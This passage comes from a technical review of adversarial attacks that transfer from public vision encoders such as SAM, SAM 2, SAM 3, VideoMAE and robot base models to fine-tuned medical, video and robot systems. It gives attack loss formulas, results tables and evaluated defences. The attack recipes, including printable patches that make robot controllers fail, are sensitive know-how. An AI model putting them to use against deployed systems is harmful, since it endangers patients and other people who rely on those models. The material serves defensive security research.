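Finally, every surrogate shared the victim's backbone, so the study doesn't measure what happens when the attacker guesses the wrong one.

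### Choosing the wrong answer

*Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*, published in May 2026, updates the 2018 method of copying another image's features. The attacker chooses any picture as a "threat image" and trains a network to produce a perturbation for each new image. The training loss is:

L = 2 · ‖E(x′) − E(xₜ)‖₂ + ‖x′ − x‖₂

E is the public encoder and xₜ is the threat image. The first term brings the features of the perturbed image close to those of the threat image, and the second keeps the visible change small. If the features match closely enough, the victim gives both images the same label, although the attacker may not know that label.

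On fine-tuned encoders, an average of 84 to 100 percent of images received the threat image's label, depending on the encoder's pre-training method. Most of these tests used small ResNet-18 encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10, so the results may overstate how well the attack works on larger models.

The paper also measures how well attacks work when the attacker chooses the wrong encoder. Perturbations made with one encoder produced the chosen label on other, differently trained encoders 56 to 81 percent of the time on average, though individual results ranged from 4 to almost 100 percent. All these encoders had the same architecture and training images, which probably made transfer easier.

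An attacker might use the same approach to make a medical model draw a believable outline in the wrong place, by altering one scan so that its embedding moves closer to another's. No one seems to have demonstrated this on a model fine-tuned from SAM. It would be harder than copying a class label, because a mask depends on features at many positions in the image.

### Comparing the two eras

No experiment has compared attacks on matching downstream models built from SAM and from an ImageNet backbone, so this comparison rests partly on measurements from separate studies and partly on inference.

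| What matters to the attacker | ImageNet backbones | SAM | Basis for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of candidates | From one default to dozens | Three original encoder sizes, plus fine-tuned versions | Inferred |
| Share of the victim inherited | Often everything except the last layer | Most or all of the encoder, sometimes the decoder too | Calculated from the designs; effect on attacks not compared |
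| Frozen weights | Common | Common, usually with small trained additions | Effect measured for classifiers; frequency inferred |
| Need for a matching task | None when attacking features | None when attacking embeddings | Measured separately for each |

An attacker who knows that a model uses the original SAM has only three encoder sizes to consider. Attackers in the ImageNet era seem to have faced more candidates, because developers could choose between many architectures and training methods. But some had just one likely candidate, since a developer who followed Google's tutorial in 2018 probably used InceptionV3. If the attacker doesn't know which version of SAM a model uses, SAM's descendants add candidates, such as MedSAM, which a hospital may have started from. No source reports how many developers used each backbone in either era.

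The effect of guessing the wrong backbone is better documented. Perturbations computed on one size of SAM's encoder do much less damage to the other two sizes. Between separately trained ImageNet classifiers, how much an attack weakens depends on the method. In the 2026 benchmark by Xiaosen Wang and colleagues, the GRA method fooled a vision transformer 46.3 percent of the time with perturbations from ResNet-50, about three times as often as MI-FGSM. The SAM and ImageNet results use different scores and perturbation budgets, so they don't show whether a wrong guess weakens attacks more with SAM or with ImageNet backbones.

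Fingerprinting hasn't carried over to SAM. The 2018 method needs a classifier with one retrained layer, but SAM's downstream models output masks and often change the encoder. An attacker who can see the target model's output could instead try a perturbation from each of SAM's three encoders, and one who can't could compute a single perturbation on all three at once. Both are plausible, but researchers have not tested them on specialist models.

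SAM's encoder holds nearly all of its parameters, but the same is true of older backbones, so SAM doesn't clearly pass on a larger share of the finished model. For example, a ResNet-50 classifier with a new layer for ten classes inherits about 23.5 million parameters from the public backbone, more than 99 percent of its total, and adds only about 20,000. The main difference is that developers can also reuse SAM's decoder, which already produces masks, whereas a classifier's last layer is useless for segmentation. Both SAMed and SAM-Adapter start from SAM's decoder. This has not helped attackers so far, because the strongest attacks on downstream models don't use the decoder.

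An attacker can rely less on frozen weights with SAM than with many older classifiers, because LoRA and adapters change the embedding without changing the original weights. This change in the embedding probably weakened MI-FGSM on SAM-Adapter's shadow model.

The cost of fully fine-tuning a large encoder probably encourages developers to use these methods. Lack of data had a similar effect in the ImageNet era. Wang and colleagues reached 98.6 percent accuracy on faces by retraining only the last layer, compared with 75.9 percent when they fine-tuned the whole model. We can't tell from either the cost or these results how many deployed models have frozen weights.

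With both ImageNet backbones and SAM, the surrogate's task doesn't need to match the victim's if the attacker targets the features. DTA's perturbations transferred from ImageNet-trained encoders to segmentation and object detection models, and perturbations from SAM transferred to models for CT scans and road maps. The strong transfer to SAM-Adapter's camouflage model suggests that a similar task may still help.

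### A difference of degree

The evidence is consistent with SAM enlarging an old problem rather than creating a new one. In 2018, Wang and colleagues warned that relying on a few central models makes those models attractive targets, and compared this to a flaw in a popular software library. Since then, researchers have repeatedly fooled downstream models by disturbing a public encoder's features. The attacks on SAM apply this method to a model that developers in many fields use for segmentation.

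SAM is also connected to the ImageNet era, because Meta initialized its encoder from MAE pre-training. A perturbation computed on the earlier MAE encoder might therefore partly work on SAM and on models fine-tuned from it. Testing this would show how much of SAM's weakness comes from MAE pre-training and how much from its segmentation training.

The main argument against this view is that SAM may make the same attack useful against many more segmentation models. An attacker could prepare perturbations on SAM's three encoders and try them against medical, satellite and industrial systems. That would be a large practical change even if the method stayed the same, but whether it happens depends on how many deployed systems share SAM's encoders, which no one has measured.

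A direct test would compare two segmenters with the same design and training data, one started from SAM and the other from an ImageNet encoder. The attacker would attack each segmenter with perturbations computed on its own public encoder, and then with perturbations computed on the other's. SAM-Road is a possible starting point because Hetang and colleagues trained versions from both kinds of weights. However, the ImageNet version was much less accurate on clean images, so researchers would first need to bring the two to similar accuracy.

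## Do SAM 2, SAM 3 and other open foundation models pass on the same weakness?

Researchers have built strong attacks on SAM 2 and SAM 3, but they tested them almost entirely on those two models rather than on models fine-tuned from them. The best evidence that fine-tuned models inherit this weakness from other public models comes from video analysis and robot control.

### What SAM 2 and SAM 3 changed

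A user marks an object once in a video, usually in the first frame, and SAM 2 outlines it in the frames that follow. The model keeps the prompt and the features of several earlier frames in a memory bank, and combines them with the current frame's embedding before the decoder draws the mask.

Developers have already built specialist models from SAM 2. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists uses in medical video, 3D segmentation and camouflaged object detection. It cites SAM2-Adapter, which covers camouflage, shadows and medical images, much as SAM-Adapter did for the original SAM. *MedicoSAM* (2025), a study of how to fine-tune SAM for medical images, compares published models, including MedSAM2.

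SAM 3 takes a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every matching object in an image or video. A detector finds the objects, and a tracker with a memory like SAM 2's follows them. Both use the output of one image encoder, which processes each image once, whatever the prompt. An attacker who corrupts that output therefore affects the results for every phrase, click and box. The attacks on SAM 3 described below cover SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, a smaller distilled version, but no specialist models.

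### A universal attack on SAM 2

SAM 2's memory makes it harder to attack through a single frame. Zhou and colleagues computed a DarkSAM perturbation on the first frame of a video and added it to all later frames, but SAM 2's masks stayed largely intact even with ε = 32. Perturbing one frame in the middle of a video also did little, because SAM 2 still used its memory of clean frames to predict the mask.

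Their own attack, UAP-SAM2, adds one universal perturbation to every frame, with ε = 10. Its loss has three parts. Semantic confusion pushes the decoder's scores for object pixels towards the background, using a random prompt in each of 256 regions so that the perturbation doesn't depend on any one prompt. Feature shift moves the embedding away from that of the clean frame and towards those of frames from other videos. Memory misalignment targets the link between neighbouring frames:

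minimise Σᵢ cos( E(xᵢ₊₁ + δ), E(xᵢ + δ) )

Here E is SAM 2's image encoder and xᵢ is frame i. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so their embeddings are normally similar. Both frames carry the same δ, so this term favours a pattern whose effect changes a lot when the image changes a little. As more perturbed frames enter the memory, the current frame matches it less. The printed formula for the whole loss adds the three parts, although the first has to fall and the other two have to rise, so the code probably reverses a sign.

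The table gives the mean IoU of SAM 2's smallest version, with click prompts, on three video datasets. The team used SAM 2 itself to optimise every attack. UAPGD is an older universal attack.

| Attack | YouTube | DAVIS | MOSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM | 64.4 | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| DarkSAM | 67.5 | 57.0 | 52.0 |
| UAD | 49.4 | 53.7 | 53.5 |
| UAPGD | 42.6 | 53.6 | 50.8 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 37.0 | 42.5 | 33.7 |

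UAP-SAM2 roughly halved SAM 2's mean IoU, which averaged more than 76 percent without an attack across the team's image and video tests. DarkSAM had reduced the original SAM's mean IoU to almost zero. SAM 2 may be more robust, but these attacks may also be weaker than they could be. When the team computed a separate perturbation for each frame, with ε = 8, SAM 2 still had a mean IoU of 42 to 47 percent on the same videos. Perturbations tailored to each frame would normally do much more damage than a universal one, and the slightly smaller budget probably doesn't explain why these didn't.

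Zhou and colleagues report that adversarial perturbations transferred between sizes and releases of SAM 2, and from SAM 2 to Sam2long, which manages memory differently to handle long videos better. But none of the models they attacked had a fine-tuned encoder, and Sam2long uses SAM 2's original weights without further training. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that transfer from SAM 2 to other segmentation models remains unclear.

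### Attacking SAM 3's decision that a concept is present

SAM 3 proposes several candidate masks for a phrase and gives each a confidence score. It also computes one presence score for whether the concept appears in the image at all. The final score of candidate i is the product of the two probabilities:

sᵢ = σ(ℓᵢ) · σ(p)

The function σ turns the raw confidence ℓᵢ and the raw presence score p into values between 0 and 1. Suppose SAM 3 finds three cats with confidences of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, and the presence probability is 0.98. The final scores are 0.93, 0.88 and 0.78, and all three masks pass a threshold of 0.5. If a perturbation lowers the presence probability to 0.5, the scores fall to 0.48, 0.45 and 0.40, and SAM 3 discards all three masks even if their outlines are perfect.

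*Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, from August 2026, presents an attack (UCD) that exploits this product. It looks for one universal perturbation with this objective:

minimise 0.5 · L_score + 0.15 · L_area + 0.5 · L_Dice − D_feat

L_score penalises high final scores among the ten best candidates. L_area is the average size of the three best masks, and L_Dice is their overlap with the masks from the clean image. D_feat is the squared distance between the perturbed and clean image features, scaled by the size of the clean features. This last term is essentially the encoder attack that Croce and Hein used on SAM.

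The researchers computed the perturbation from 100 images with up to four phrases each, using ε = 8, and tested it on five datasets. They compared it with older attacks re-optimised on SAM 3, including a cross-prompt attack from *Robust SAM* (2025) that targets clicks and boxes together. The scores are average precision for masks.

| Universal attack on SAM 3 | Mask average precision (%) |
|---|---|
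| None | 59.4 |
| DarkSAM | 59.5 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 56.8 |
| Cross-prompt attack | 47.5 |
| UMI-GRAT | 21.8 |
| UCD | 18.7 |

The presence score seems to matter less than the attack's design suggests. Average precision stayed at 57.3 percent when the researchers targeted only the presence score instead of the product, but fell to 37.5 percent when they targeted only the candidates' own confidence. Feature distance contributed the most of the loss terms. UMI-GRAT, which Xia and colleagues designed for SAM's embedding before SAM 3 existed, came within about three points of UCD. SAM 3's encoder therefore looks like a bigger weakness than its new decision step.

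In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published AdvPCS, a universal attack on SAM 3 that also targets the detector. It pushes both the presence score and the candidates' scores towards a probability of 1 percent. At each stage, it picks the prompts that are hardest to defeat from several rewordings of the phrase, click positions and box sizes. With ε = 10, it lowered SAM 3's mean IoU from 81.7 to 2.5 percent on still images and from 77.7 to 18.3 percent on video.

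The two studies report different results for UAP-SAM2. It barely affected SAM 3 in the August tests, but in the September tests it lowered mean IoU on still images to 11.6 percent. The amount of optimisation probably explains much of the difference. The UCD team made 200 updates, two for each of 100 images. Zhou and colleagues made 22,500 updates by going through 1,500 frames 15 times, and they allowed a larger perturbation. The August figures for older attacks may therefore make SAM 3 look more resistant than it is.

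### Three attempts to defend SAM 3

The UCD team tried three defences, and none restored SAM 3's performance without a drawback. The first was prompt ensembling, which prompts the model with four wordings of the same concept, such as "all cats" and "a photo of cats", and merges the results. This lowered average precision on clean images from 59.4 to 16.6 percent, below SAM 3's undefended score under attack. When the images were attacked, average precision with the defence fell to 2.0 percent.

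Fine-tuning the head did not hurt performance on clean images, but it gave little protection. The team froze the image and text encoders and retrained the rest of the model on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. Average precision was then 60.6 percent on clean images and 20.8 percent under the original perturbation, only about two points higher than before retraining. Under a new perturbation computed against the retrained model, it was 32.3 percent. An attacker could reuse the original perturbation, so 20.8 percent is the better guide to the model's robustness.

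The retrained head couldn't compensate for the perturbation even though it was trained on it, probably because the corrupted features no longer contain enough information about the objects. If so, developers who build on a frozen SAM 3 encoder can't expect a new head to protect them.

For video, the team tried temporal filtering, which keeps an object only if its score stays high over several frames and its mask overlaps the previous one. In one test, they perturbed the first frame of each clip and scored the 14 clean frames after it. The attack lowered average precision from 47.5 to 43.5 percent without the filter and from 31.4 to 28.9 percent with it. The filter made the attack's effect smaller, but it also lowered average precision on unattacked video by 16 points, four times the drop the attack caused without the filter.

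### From one SAM generation to the next

There is little direct evidence on whether a perturbation made on the original SAM works on SAM 2, or one made on SAM 2 works on SAM 3. *Vanish into Thin Air* (Zhou et al.) reports that DarkSAM lowered SAM's score by 98.25 percent on two video datasets but SAM 2's by only 22.26 percent. The paper describes this as a test of transfer, but doesn't say whether the same perturbation was used on both models or a new one was computed for SAM 2.

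Their other results suggest that the perturbation was a new one, optimised on SAM 2. When they optimised DarkSAM on SAM 2, the model's average score on the same two datasets was 59.7 percent. If that was a fall of 22.26 percent, SAM 2 must have started at about 77 percent, which fits its reported average of more than 76 percent. The comparison would then show that DarkSAM's method works poorly against SAM 2, but not how well a perturbation made on SAM transfers to it.

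*Robust SAM* leaves the same question open. With ε = 16, its cross-prompt attack removed more than half of the correct mask in 60 to 76 percent of cases on SAM, depending on the dataset, and in 33 to 37 percent on SAM 2. The UCD team re-optimised all the older attacks for SAM 3, so their table doesn't measure transfer from SAM or SAM 2 either.

Perturbations carry over within the SAM 3 family. The UCD perturbation from SAM 3 lowered SAM 3.1's average precision from 45.8 to 13.7 percent. That is a relative loss of 70 percent, compared with 68 percent on SAM 3 itself. Zhou and colleagues also found strong transfer among SAM 3, SAM 3.1 and EfficientSAM3, but warn that AdvPCS may not work on SAM or SAM 2 because those models have no detector to attack.

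An encoder attack avoids that limitation, because all three generations have an image encoder. But Meta gave each generation a new encoder with its own weights, and attacks weaken considerably even when transferred between the three sizes of the original SAM. An attacker would therefore probably need to know which generation a specialist model came from.

### Video models with frozen and fine-tuned encoders

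The video study by Lu and colleagues uses the same threat model as the attacks through SAM. Besides MI-FGSM, they tested their own Transferable Video Attack (TVA), which adds two terms to the ordinary embedding distance. The first makes each perturbed frame's embedding less similar to that of its own clean frame than to those of other frames. The second makes neighbouring perturbed frames less similar to each other. Nearly all of the improvement came from the first term, which lowered the average score of four action detectors from 9.9 to 1.4 percent when added to MI-FGSM. The second term alone lowered it only to 9.1 percent.

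The table compares the attacks on each detector, with the public VideoMAE encoder as the surrogate. FTM is a recent attack that mixes clean features into the perturbed ones.

| Mean average precision (%) | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 50.4 | 49.9 | 49.9 | 53.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.7 | 6.8 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| TVA with MI-FGSM | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
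| TVA with FTM | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

Fine-tuning gave AdaTAD some protection against MI-FGSM but very little against TVA. On a second dataset, TVA with FTM lowered AdaTAD's score from 36.1 to 5.7 percent. However, Lu and colleagues describe AdaTAD as an example of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, so it probably still contains most of VideoMAE's original weights, which makes it more like SAMed than SAM-Road.

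Besides action detection, the study includes 23 tasks in which chat models answer questions about videos using a frozen public encoder. Lu and colleagues report the share of correct answers that an attack turned into wrong ones. With the encoder LanguageBind, this share was 42.1 percent for TVA and 29.5 percent for I-FGSM on VideoLLaVA across 20 tasks. On LLaVA-NeXT, TVA reached 52.8 percent, only slightly more than MI-FGSM's 51.5 percent. The comparisons don't include random noise, which might also have changed some of these answers.

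Lu and colleagues also tested perturbations made with the public encoder SigLIP on two commercial models, using a larger budget of ε = 16. On one task, the perturbations changed 48.8 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's correct answers and 33.3 percent of GPT-5 mini's. The researchers couldn't inspect either model's weights, so these results may reflect ordinary transfer between unrelated encoders.

### Robot controllers fine-tuned from a public base model

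Vision-language-action models control robots. They encode a camera image and a written instruction, then pass both to a language model that outputs movements. Developers fine-tune a public base model for particular tasks.

Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, attacked three such models in simulation. They used a visible patch rather than a faint pattern. The patch was 50 × 50 pixels, about 5 percent of the camera image, and an attacker could in principle print it and place it in front of a robot. They optimised it to change both the image's embeddings and how closely those embeddings match the words of the instruction. This requires access to the encoders but not to the rest of the model.

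The team then computed patches on each victim's base model and tested them on the fine-tuned version. The table shows the share of tasks that the robot failed, averaged over four groups of ten tasks.

| Fine-tuned model | No patch | Random patch | Patch from base model | Patch from fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 75.1% | 100% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 29.8% | 64.8% |
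| π₀ | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% | 46.1% |

Compared with no patch, the patches from the base models raised the robots' failure rates by 49.8, 27.0 and 9.3 percentage points. But a patch of random noise, which requires no knowledge of any model, also made the robots fail more often. Compared with the random patch, the patches from the base models raised the failure rates by 28.4, 15.5 and 4.5 points.

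Patches computed on the fine-tuned models did more damage than random patches. Patches computed on the base model achieved 53 percent of that increase on OpenVLA, 31 percent on OpenVLA-OFT and 17 percent on π₀. Some of the weakness therefore survived fine-tuning in all three models, but only a small part did in π₀.

The study doesn't isolate the reason for these differences, because the models vary in more than their fine-tuning. OpenVLA uses one camera, while the other two also use a camera on the robot's wrist. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on several views makes the encoder more robust. They also tested patches made from one group of tasks on the other groups, and these worked nearly as well on OpenVLA. But they computed those patches on the fine-tuned models, so the test doesn't cover an attacker who lacks both the fine-tuned model and its data.

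### Inherited weakness or just a weak base model?

A test can show that a weakness survives fine-tuning only if the attacker computes the perturbation on the public model and the victim's encoder has changed. The table applies both conditions to the victim in each study that comes closest to meeting them.

| Attack | Closest test | Did fine-tuning change the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2 | Sam2long | No, there was no further training |
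| UCD on SAM 3 | SAM 3 with a retrained head | No, it stayed frozen |
| TVA on video models | AdaTAD | Yes |
| Patches on robot controllers | Three fine-tuned controllers | Almost certainly |

The robot patches depend only on the encoders. Patches from the base model did much less damage than patches from the fine-tuned one, which suggests that fine-tuning changed the encoders.

Models fine-tuned from SAM 2 and SAM 3 probably inherit some of this weakness too, given the results for AdaTAD, the robot controllers and ImageNet classifiers. How much they inherit is harder to predict, because the same kind of attack almost disabled AdaTAD but affected π₀ little more than a random patch did.

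SAM2-Adapter would be a good first test because it adapts SAM 2 to camouflage and shadow detection, the same two tasks on which Xia and colleagues attacked SAM-Adapter. Running UMI-GRAT on SAM 2's public encoder and trying the perturbations on SAM2-Adapter would show whether the newer encoder passes on more of its weakness than the original SAM encoder does, or less. The test could also include random noise and an unrelated encoder as controls, which the original experiments lacked.

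## What can people who build on open segmentation models do about it?

Developers can start from a public encoder that withstands adversarial perturbations better, train their own model to withstand them, or check images and masks once the model is in use. Each approach has some experimental support, which comes from work on other attacks on SAM and on image classifiers. No one appears to have tested any defence against UMI-GRAT or VeSCA; Xia et al. and Qin et al. attacked only undefended models.

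### A more robust public encoder

If a publisher such as Meta hardened its encoder, small perturbations would change the embedding less, and every downstream model that kept the encoder would benefit. The protection would hold even if attackers downloaded the hardened weights, because the perturbations they found would still be weaker.

In *ASAM*, Li, Xiao and Tang (2024) trained SAM on adversarial examples, but their goal was higher accuracy on ordinary images. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to turn a photograph into a compact code, adjusted the code so that SAM made more mistakes, and turned it back into a picture. The results look natural, though objects may blend into the background or show more intricate detail.

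*Supplementary Material for ASAM* (2024) reports that training only the decoder's output token raised average mean IoU on five datasets from 73.2 to 74.5 percent. Training the whole decoder lowered it to 69.9 percent, and training all of SAM lowered it to 67.5 percent. The gains also carried over to specialist models. A shadow detector made with SAM-Adapter had an error of 4.58 percent when it started from ASAM, compared with 5.44 percent when it started from SAM.

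ASAM has the same encoder as the public SAM, so a perturbation computed on SAM shifts ASAM's embedding exactly as much as it shifts SAM's. Li and colleagues report ASAM's accuracy on clean images but not its resistance to perturbations.

*Robust SAM* does change the encoder, but only in its last convolution layers, which come after the transformer blocks. It splits each layer's weight matrix into three parts:

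W = U P Vᵀ

Vᵀ separates the layer's input into distinct patterns, P multiplies each pattern by one number (its singular value), and U combines the results into the output. Training changes only the 512 numbers in P. It can strengthen or weaken patterns that SAM already uses, but it can't add new ones. If a perturbation acts mainly through a pattern with a singular value of 2, lowering that value to 0.5 removes three quarters of the perturbation's effect and of any useful information in the same pattern.

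The team trained these numbers on perturbed images from VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, and the correct masks. The table shows mean IoU in percent before and after this training. The attack is the team's own cross-prompt attack with ε = 16.

| Images | Under attack | Clean, clicks | Clean, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 6.4 → 35.0 | 53.5 → 71.3 | 87.1 → 80.9 |
| COCO | 5.9 → 29.6 | 38.1 → 54.8 | 78.8 → 64.2 |
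| SA-1B | 8.1 → 36.0 | 32.0 → 28.7 | 94.0 → 74.0 |

The defended model does much better under attack, but with box prompts it still loses more than half of its accuracy, and it loses 6 to 20 points on clean images. The improvement with click prompts on VOC and COCO probably has little to do with robustness. A single click is often ambiguous, and training on VOC's masks would teach the model to choose the whole object.

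*Robust SAM* describes no test in which the attacker recomputed the perturbation on the defended model. Attackers would do this if Robust SAM replaced SAM as the public model. The results are therefore more relevant to a developer who applies the defense privately while the attacker still uses the original SAM.

### Does robustness survive fine-tuning?

Research on classifiers suggests that developers can make a fine-tuned model more robust by starting from a robust one. According to *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019), much of a robust classifier's resistance to attack lies in its feature extractor, which developers can reuse for a new task without further adversarial training. Starting from an ordinary model can give higher accuracy on clean images, but lifelong-learning techniques, which help a model learn new tasks without forgetting old ones, can close the gap. *Optimism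 in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, also reports that robust models remain more robust after fine-tuning.

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports a more favourable result for accuracy. Across 12 classification tasks, features from robust models consistently gave higher accuracy on clean images than features from standard models. One possible reason for the difference is that this study trained models at several levels of robustness and picked the most accurate one for each comparison. The most accurate model may not resist attacks strongly enough to be useful as a defence.

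There seems to be no similar test with SAM. Freezing a robust SAM encoder would preserve its resistance to changes in the embedding. LoRA or full fine-tuning on clean images could weaken that resistance, because ordinary training doesn't optimize for it.

### Adversarial training on the downstream task

Developers who can't wait for a better public encoder can train their own model on perturbed images. Standard adversarial training looks for weights θ that work well even under the worst perturbation within the budget:

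minimise over θ: average of [ max L( f_θ(x + δ), y ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct mask or label. At each training step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it on the perturbed images. With a ten-step attack, each training step needs about 11 gradient computations instead of one. At the speed that Xia and colleagues measured for MI-FGSM on SAM's smallest encoder, perturbing 10,000 images takes about 53 minutes. Repeating this for 50 passes through the data would take about 44 hours on one graphics card, which would be feasible for many developers.

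It is difficult to protect the model while keeping it accurate. Zhou, Li and colleagues studied this with image classifiers built on public ResNet-18 encoders in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024). When they froze the encoder and adversarially trained only the new layer, universal perturbations still changed more than half of the predictions on average. The retrained head that failed to protect SAM 3 had the same weakness because it also relied on a frozen public encoder. Adversarially training the entire classifier made it more robust but much less accurate.

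Their own method, Gen-AF, has two stages. The first trains the whole model on perturbed images, with a learning rate 50 times lower for the encoder than for the new classifier. It also tries to preserve the relationships between images that the encoder has learned. For each pair of images i and j, it computes a weight W from their features, once for the clean images (c) and once for the perturbed ones (a), and penalises any difference:

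L_gr = Σ [ Wᶜ · log(Wᶜ / Wᵃ) + (1 − Wᶜ) · log( (1 − Wᶜ) / (1 − Wᵃ) ) ]

If a perturbation leaves every weight unchanged, this loss is zero. If it lowers a weight from 0.5 to 0.25, that pair adds about 0.14.

The second stage tries to recover lost accuracy. Gen-AF slightly alters the weights of one layer at a time and measures how much the loss on perturbed images can rise. It then freezes all but the 20 percent of layers that matter least for robustness and retrains those on clean images.

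The table shows results for one encoder, pre-trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on STL10. TRADES and MART are forms of adversarial training designed to lose less accuracy.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AdvEncoder (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 62.8 | Not listed |
| Standard adversarial training | 22.2 | 19.0 |
| MART | 42.8 | 42.4 |
| TRADES | 50.8 | 50.7 |
| Gen-AF | 68.7 | 62.3 |

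Gen-AF was also about three times faster per training pass than fine-tuning with TRADES, but its results varied widely between encoders. One model's accuracy fell from 84.4 percent on clean images to 14.2 percent under PAP, and another model lost nearly 23 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary fine-tuning. In several other cases, Gen-AF raised clean accuracy by more than ten points. Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, so the models with ordinary fine-tuning may have been trained less effectively.

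The encoder needed a low learning rate. In a test of the first stage, clean accuracy fell from 77.8 percent at a rate of 0.0001 to 56.1 percent at 0.001 and 24.5 percent at 0.01. An encoder trained at such a low rate probably stays close to the public one, yet Gen-AF still made it more robust. Small changes to the encoder may therefore help if training targets the perturbation.

A developer could adapt Gen-AF to SAM by replacing the classification loss with a segmentation loss, but no one seems to have tried. Gen-AF's main tests also used only universal perturbations, which are usually weaker than perturbations computed for each image, such as those UMI-GRAT and VeSCA produce.

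### What fuller fine-tuning costs

Retraining the whole encoder without perturbed images gives limited protection, as the results for ImageNet classifiers and SAM-Road showed. It also needs more computing and data. In the *Robust SAM* comparison, full fine-tuning changed about 94 million parameters and processed 3.3 images per second, while LoRA changed 144,000 parameters and processed 5.2 images per second.

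Data may be the greater obstacle. When the team fully fine-tuned SAM on the perturbed VOC images, following MedSAM's approach, mean IoU under the cross-prompt attack rose only from 6.4 to 8.7 percent. On clean SA-1B images with box prompts, it fell from 94.0 to 8.6 percent. The team attributes this to overfitting. The learning rate may also have contributed. It was 0.001 for every method, and Zhou and colleagues lost more than 20 points of accuracy when they used the same rate for an encoder.

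A hospital with a few dozen labelled scans is unlikely to gain much security by switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning. It would do better to use its computing budget to add perturbed scans to the training data and let the encoder adapt slowly.

### Training for blur and noise

*RobustMedSAM*, published in April 2026, shows how a model can become robust to degraded images but remain exposed to adversarial attacks. It combines MedSAM's encoder with a decoder from RobustSAM, another team's model for degraded photographs. RobustSAM is unrelated to Robust SAM. The developers freeze the encoder and train the decoder on pairs of clean and degraded medical images, covering 12 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and patient motion.

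With three clicks per object, the model averaged a Dice score of 0.719 on degraded images, compared with 0.613 for SAM. With boxes, it scored 0.804, about the same as MedSAM's 0.801. With clicks on clean images, it scored only 0.620, lower than on degraded ones, probably because the main segmentation loss used only the degraded image of each pair.

RobustMedSAM's developers didn't test it against adversarial attacks. Because it contains MedSAM's public encoder unchanged, an attacker could compute a perturbation on MedSAM that shifts the embedding just as far in RobustMedSAM. The decoder has learned to handle embeddings of blurred or noisy images, which may not resemble at all those an attacker produces. The developers also tried adjusting singular values in the encoder, much as Robust SAM does, but this lowered the Dice score on clean images to 0.470 and didn't improve the average on degraded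 ones.

### Cleaning the input

Blurring an image, compressing it or adding noise to it before it reaches the model requires no retraining. Zhou and colleagues tested 19 such transformations on a traffic-sign classifier, each at five levels of severity. Even at the highest level, the AdvEncoder attack changed more than 40 percent of predictions. The PAP attack changed more than 55 percent under every transformation except Gaussian blur.

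Stronger transformations also lowered accuracy on clean images. Simulated fog and snow cut accuracy by more than 50 percent on average even at the mildest level, though few developers would choose these as defences. Pruning, which removes some of the encoder's parameters, had little effect on the attacks until at least 60 percent of the parameters were gone, and by then accuracy had fallen by nearly 30 percent. Distillation, which trains a new encoder to imitate the old one, left the average attack success rate above 50 percent.

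Transformations were more useful when combined with adversarial training. To defend against visible patches, Zhou and colleagues degraded the image before passing it to a classifier trained with Gen-AF. The classifier recognised more than 90 percent of the patched traffic signs and lost little accuracy on clean ones.

The best evidence for SAM itself is that its option to segment several crops separately gave some protection until Croce and Hein computed the perturbation on random crops. Many transferable attacks on SAM already move, rotate or rescale the image at each step, so they may also withstand simple filters better than the universal perturbations in the classifier tests did.

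### Detecting an attack

A developer can also try to detect corrupted results instead of preventing them. For organ segmentation, software could check that the liver is present, has a plausible volume and changes smoothly from slice to slice. These checks would take very little computation and would catch the nearly empty masks that SAMed produced under the UMI-GRAT attack. They would work less well for roads or tumours, where an empty mask can be correct.

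Developers could also try to detect attacks by looking for unusual signals inside the model. Arakelyan and colleagues found that adversarial images changed how uncertain classifiers were about their predictions, and suggested that larger changes make an attack easier to detect, but they didn't build a detector. A detector that looks for unusual SAM embeddings might miss VeSCA, which pulls the perturbed embedding towards the average embedding of SAM's training images.

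Comparing the model's mask with a second model's looks more promising. A hospital could run its SAM-based model alongside a U-Net it trained from scratch and have a person review any scan on which the two masks differ greatly. In Malik and colleagues' tests, ordinary pixel perturbations did little damage to unrelated CT models, so a perturbation that ruins SAMed's mask would probably leave the U-Net's mostly intact, making the disagreement obvious.

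A second model used to check the first needs a different origin. MedSAM would be a poor check on SAMed because both come from SAM, and a model that started from MAE might also share some of SAM's weaknesses. Comparing the two models' outputs requires extra computing and causes false alarms. If the models disagree strongly on 2 percent of 500 clean scans a day, someone has to review ten scans a day unnecessarily. The comparison can also fail against attacks such as VAFA, which damaged unrelated medical models too. No one appears to have tested it against perturbations generated using SAM.

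### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

A defence that stops every existing perturbation can still fail against new ones designed to evade it. Suppose a filter replaces two neighbouring pixels with their average. If a perturbation raises one pixel by 10 and lowers the other by 10, the filter removes it. An attacker who knows about the filter can raise both pixels by 10, and the average still rises by 10. The filter forces the attacker to use smoother patterns, but developers can measure how much this helps only by testing such patterns. Detectors have the same problem. In a 2017 paper that Arakelyan and colleagues cite, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples.

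| Defence | Attacks in the tests | Did the attack adapt to the defence? |
|---|---|---|
| ASAM | None | – |
| Robust SAM | Three attacks on SAM | None described |
| Gen-AF | Five universal attacks on classifiers | Not in the main tests |
| RobustMedSAM | None, only image degradation | – |
| SAM's multi-crop option | Embedding attack on SAM | Yes, and it succeeded |

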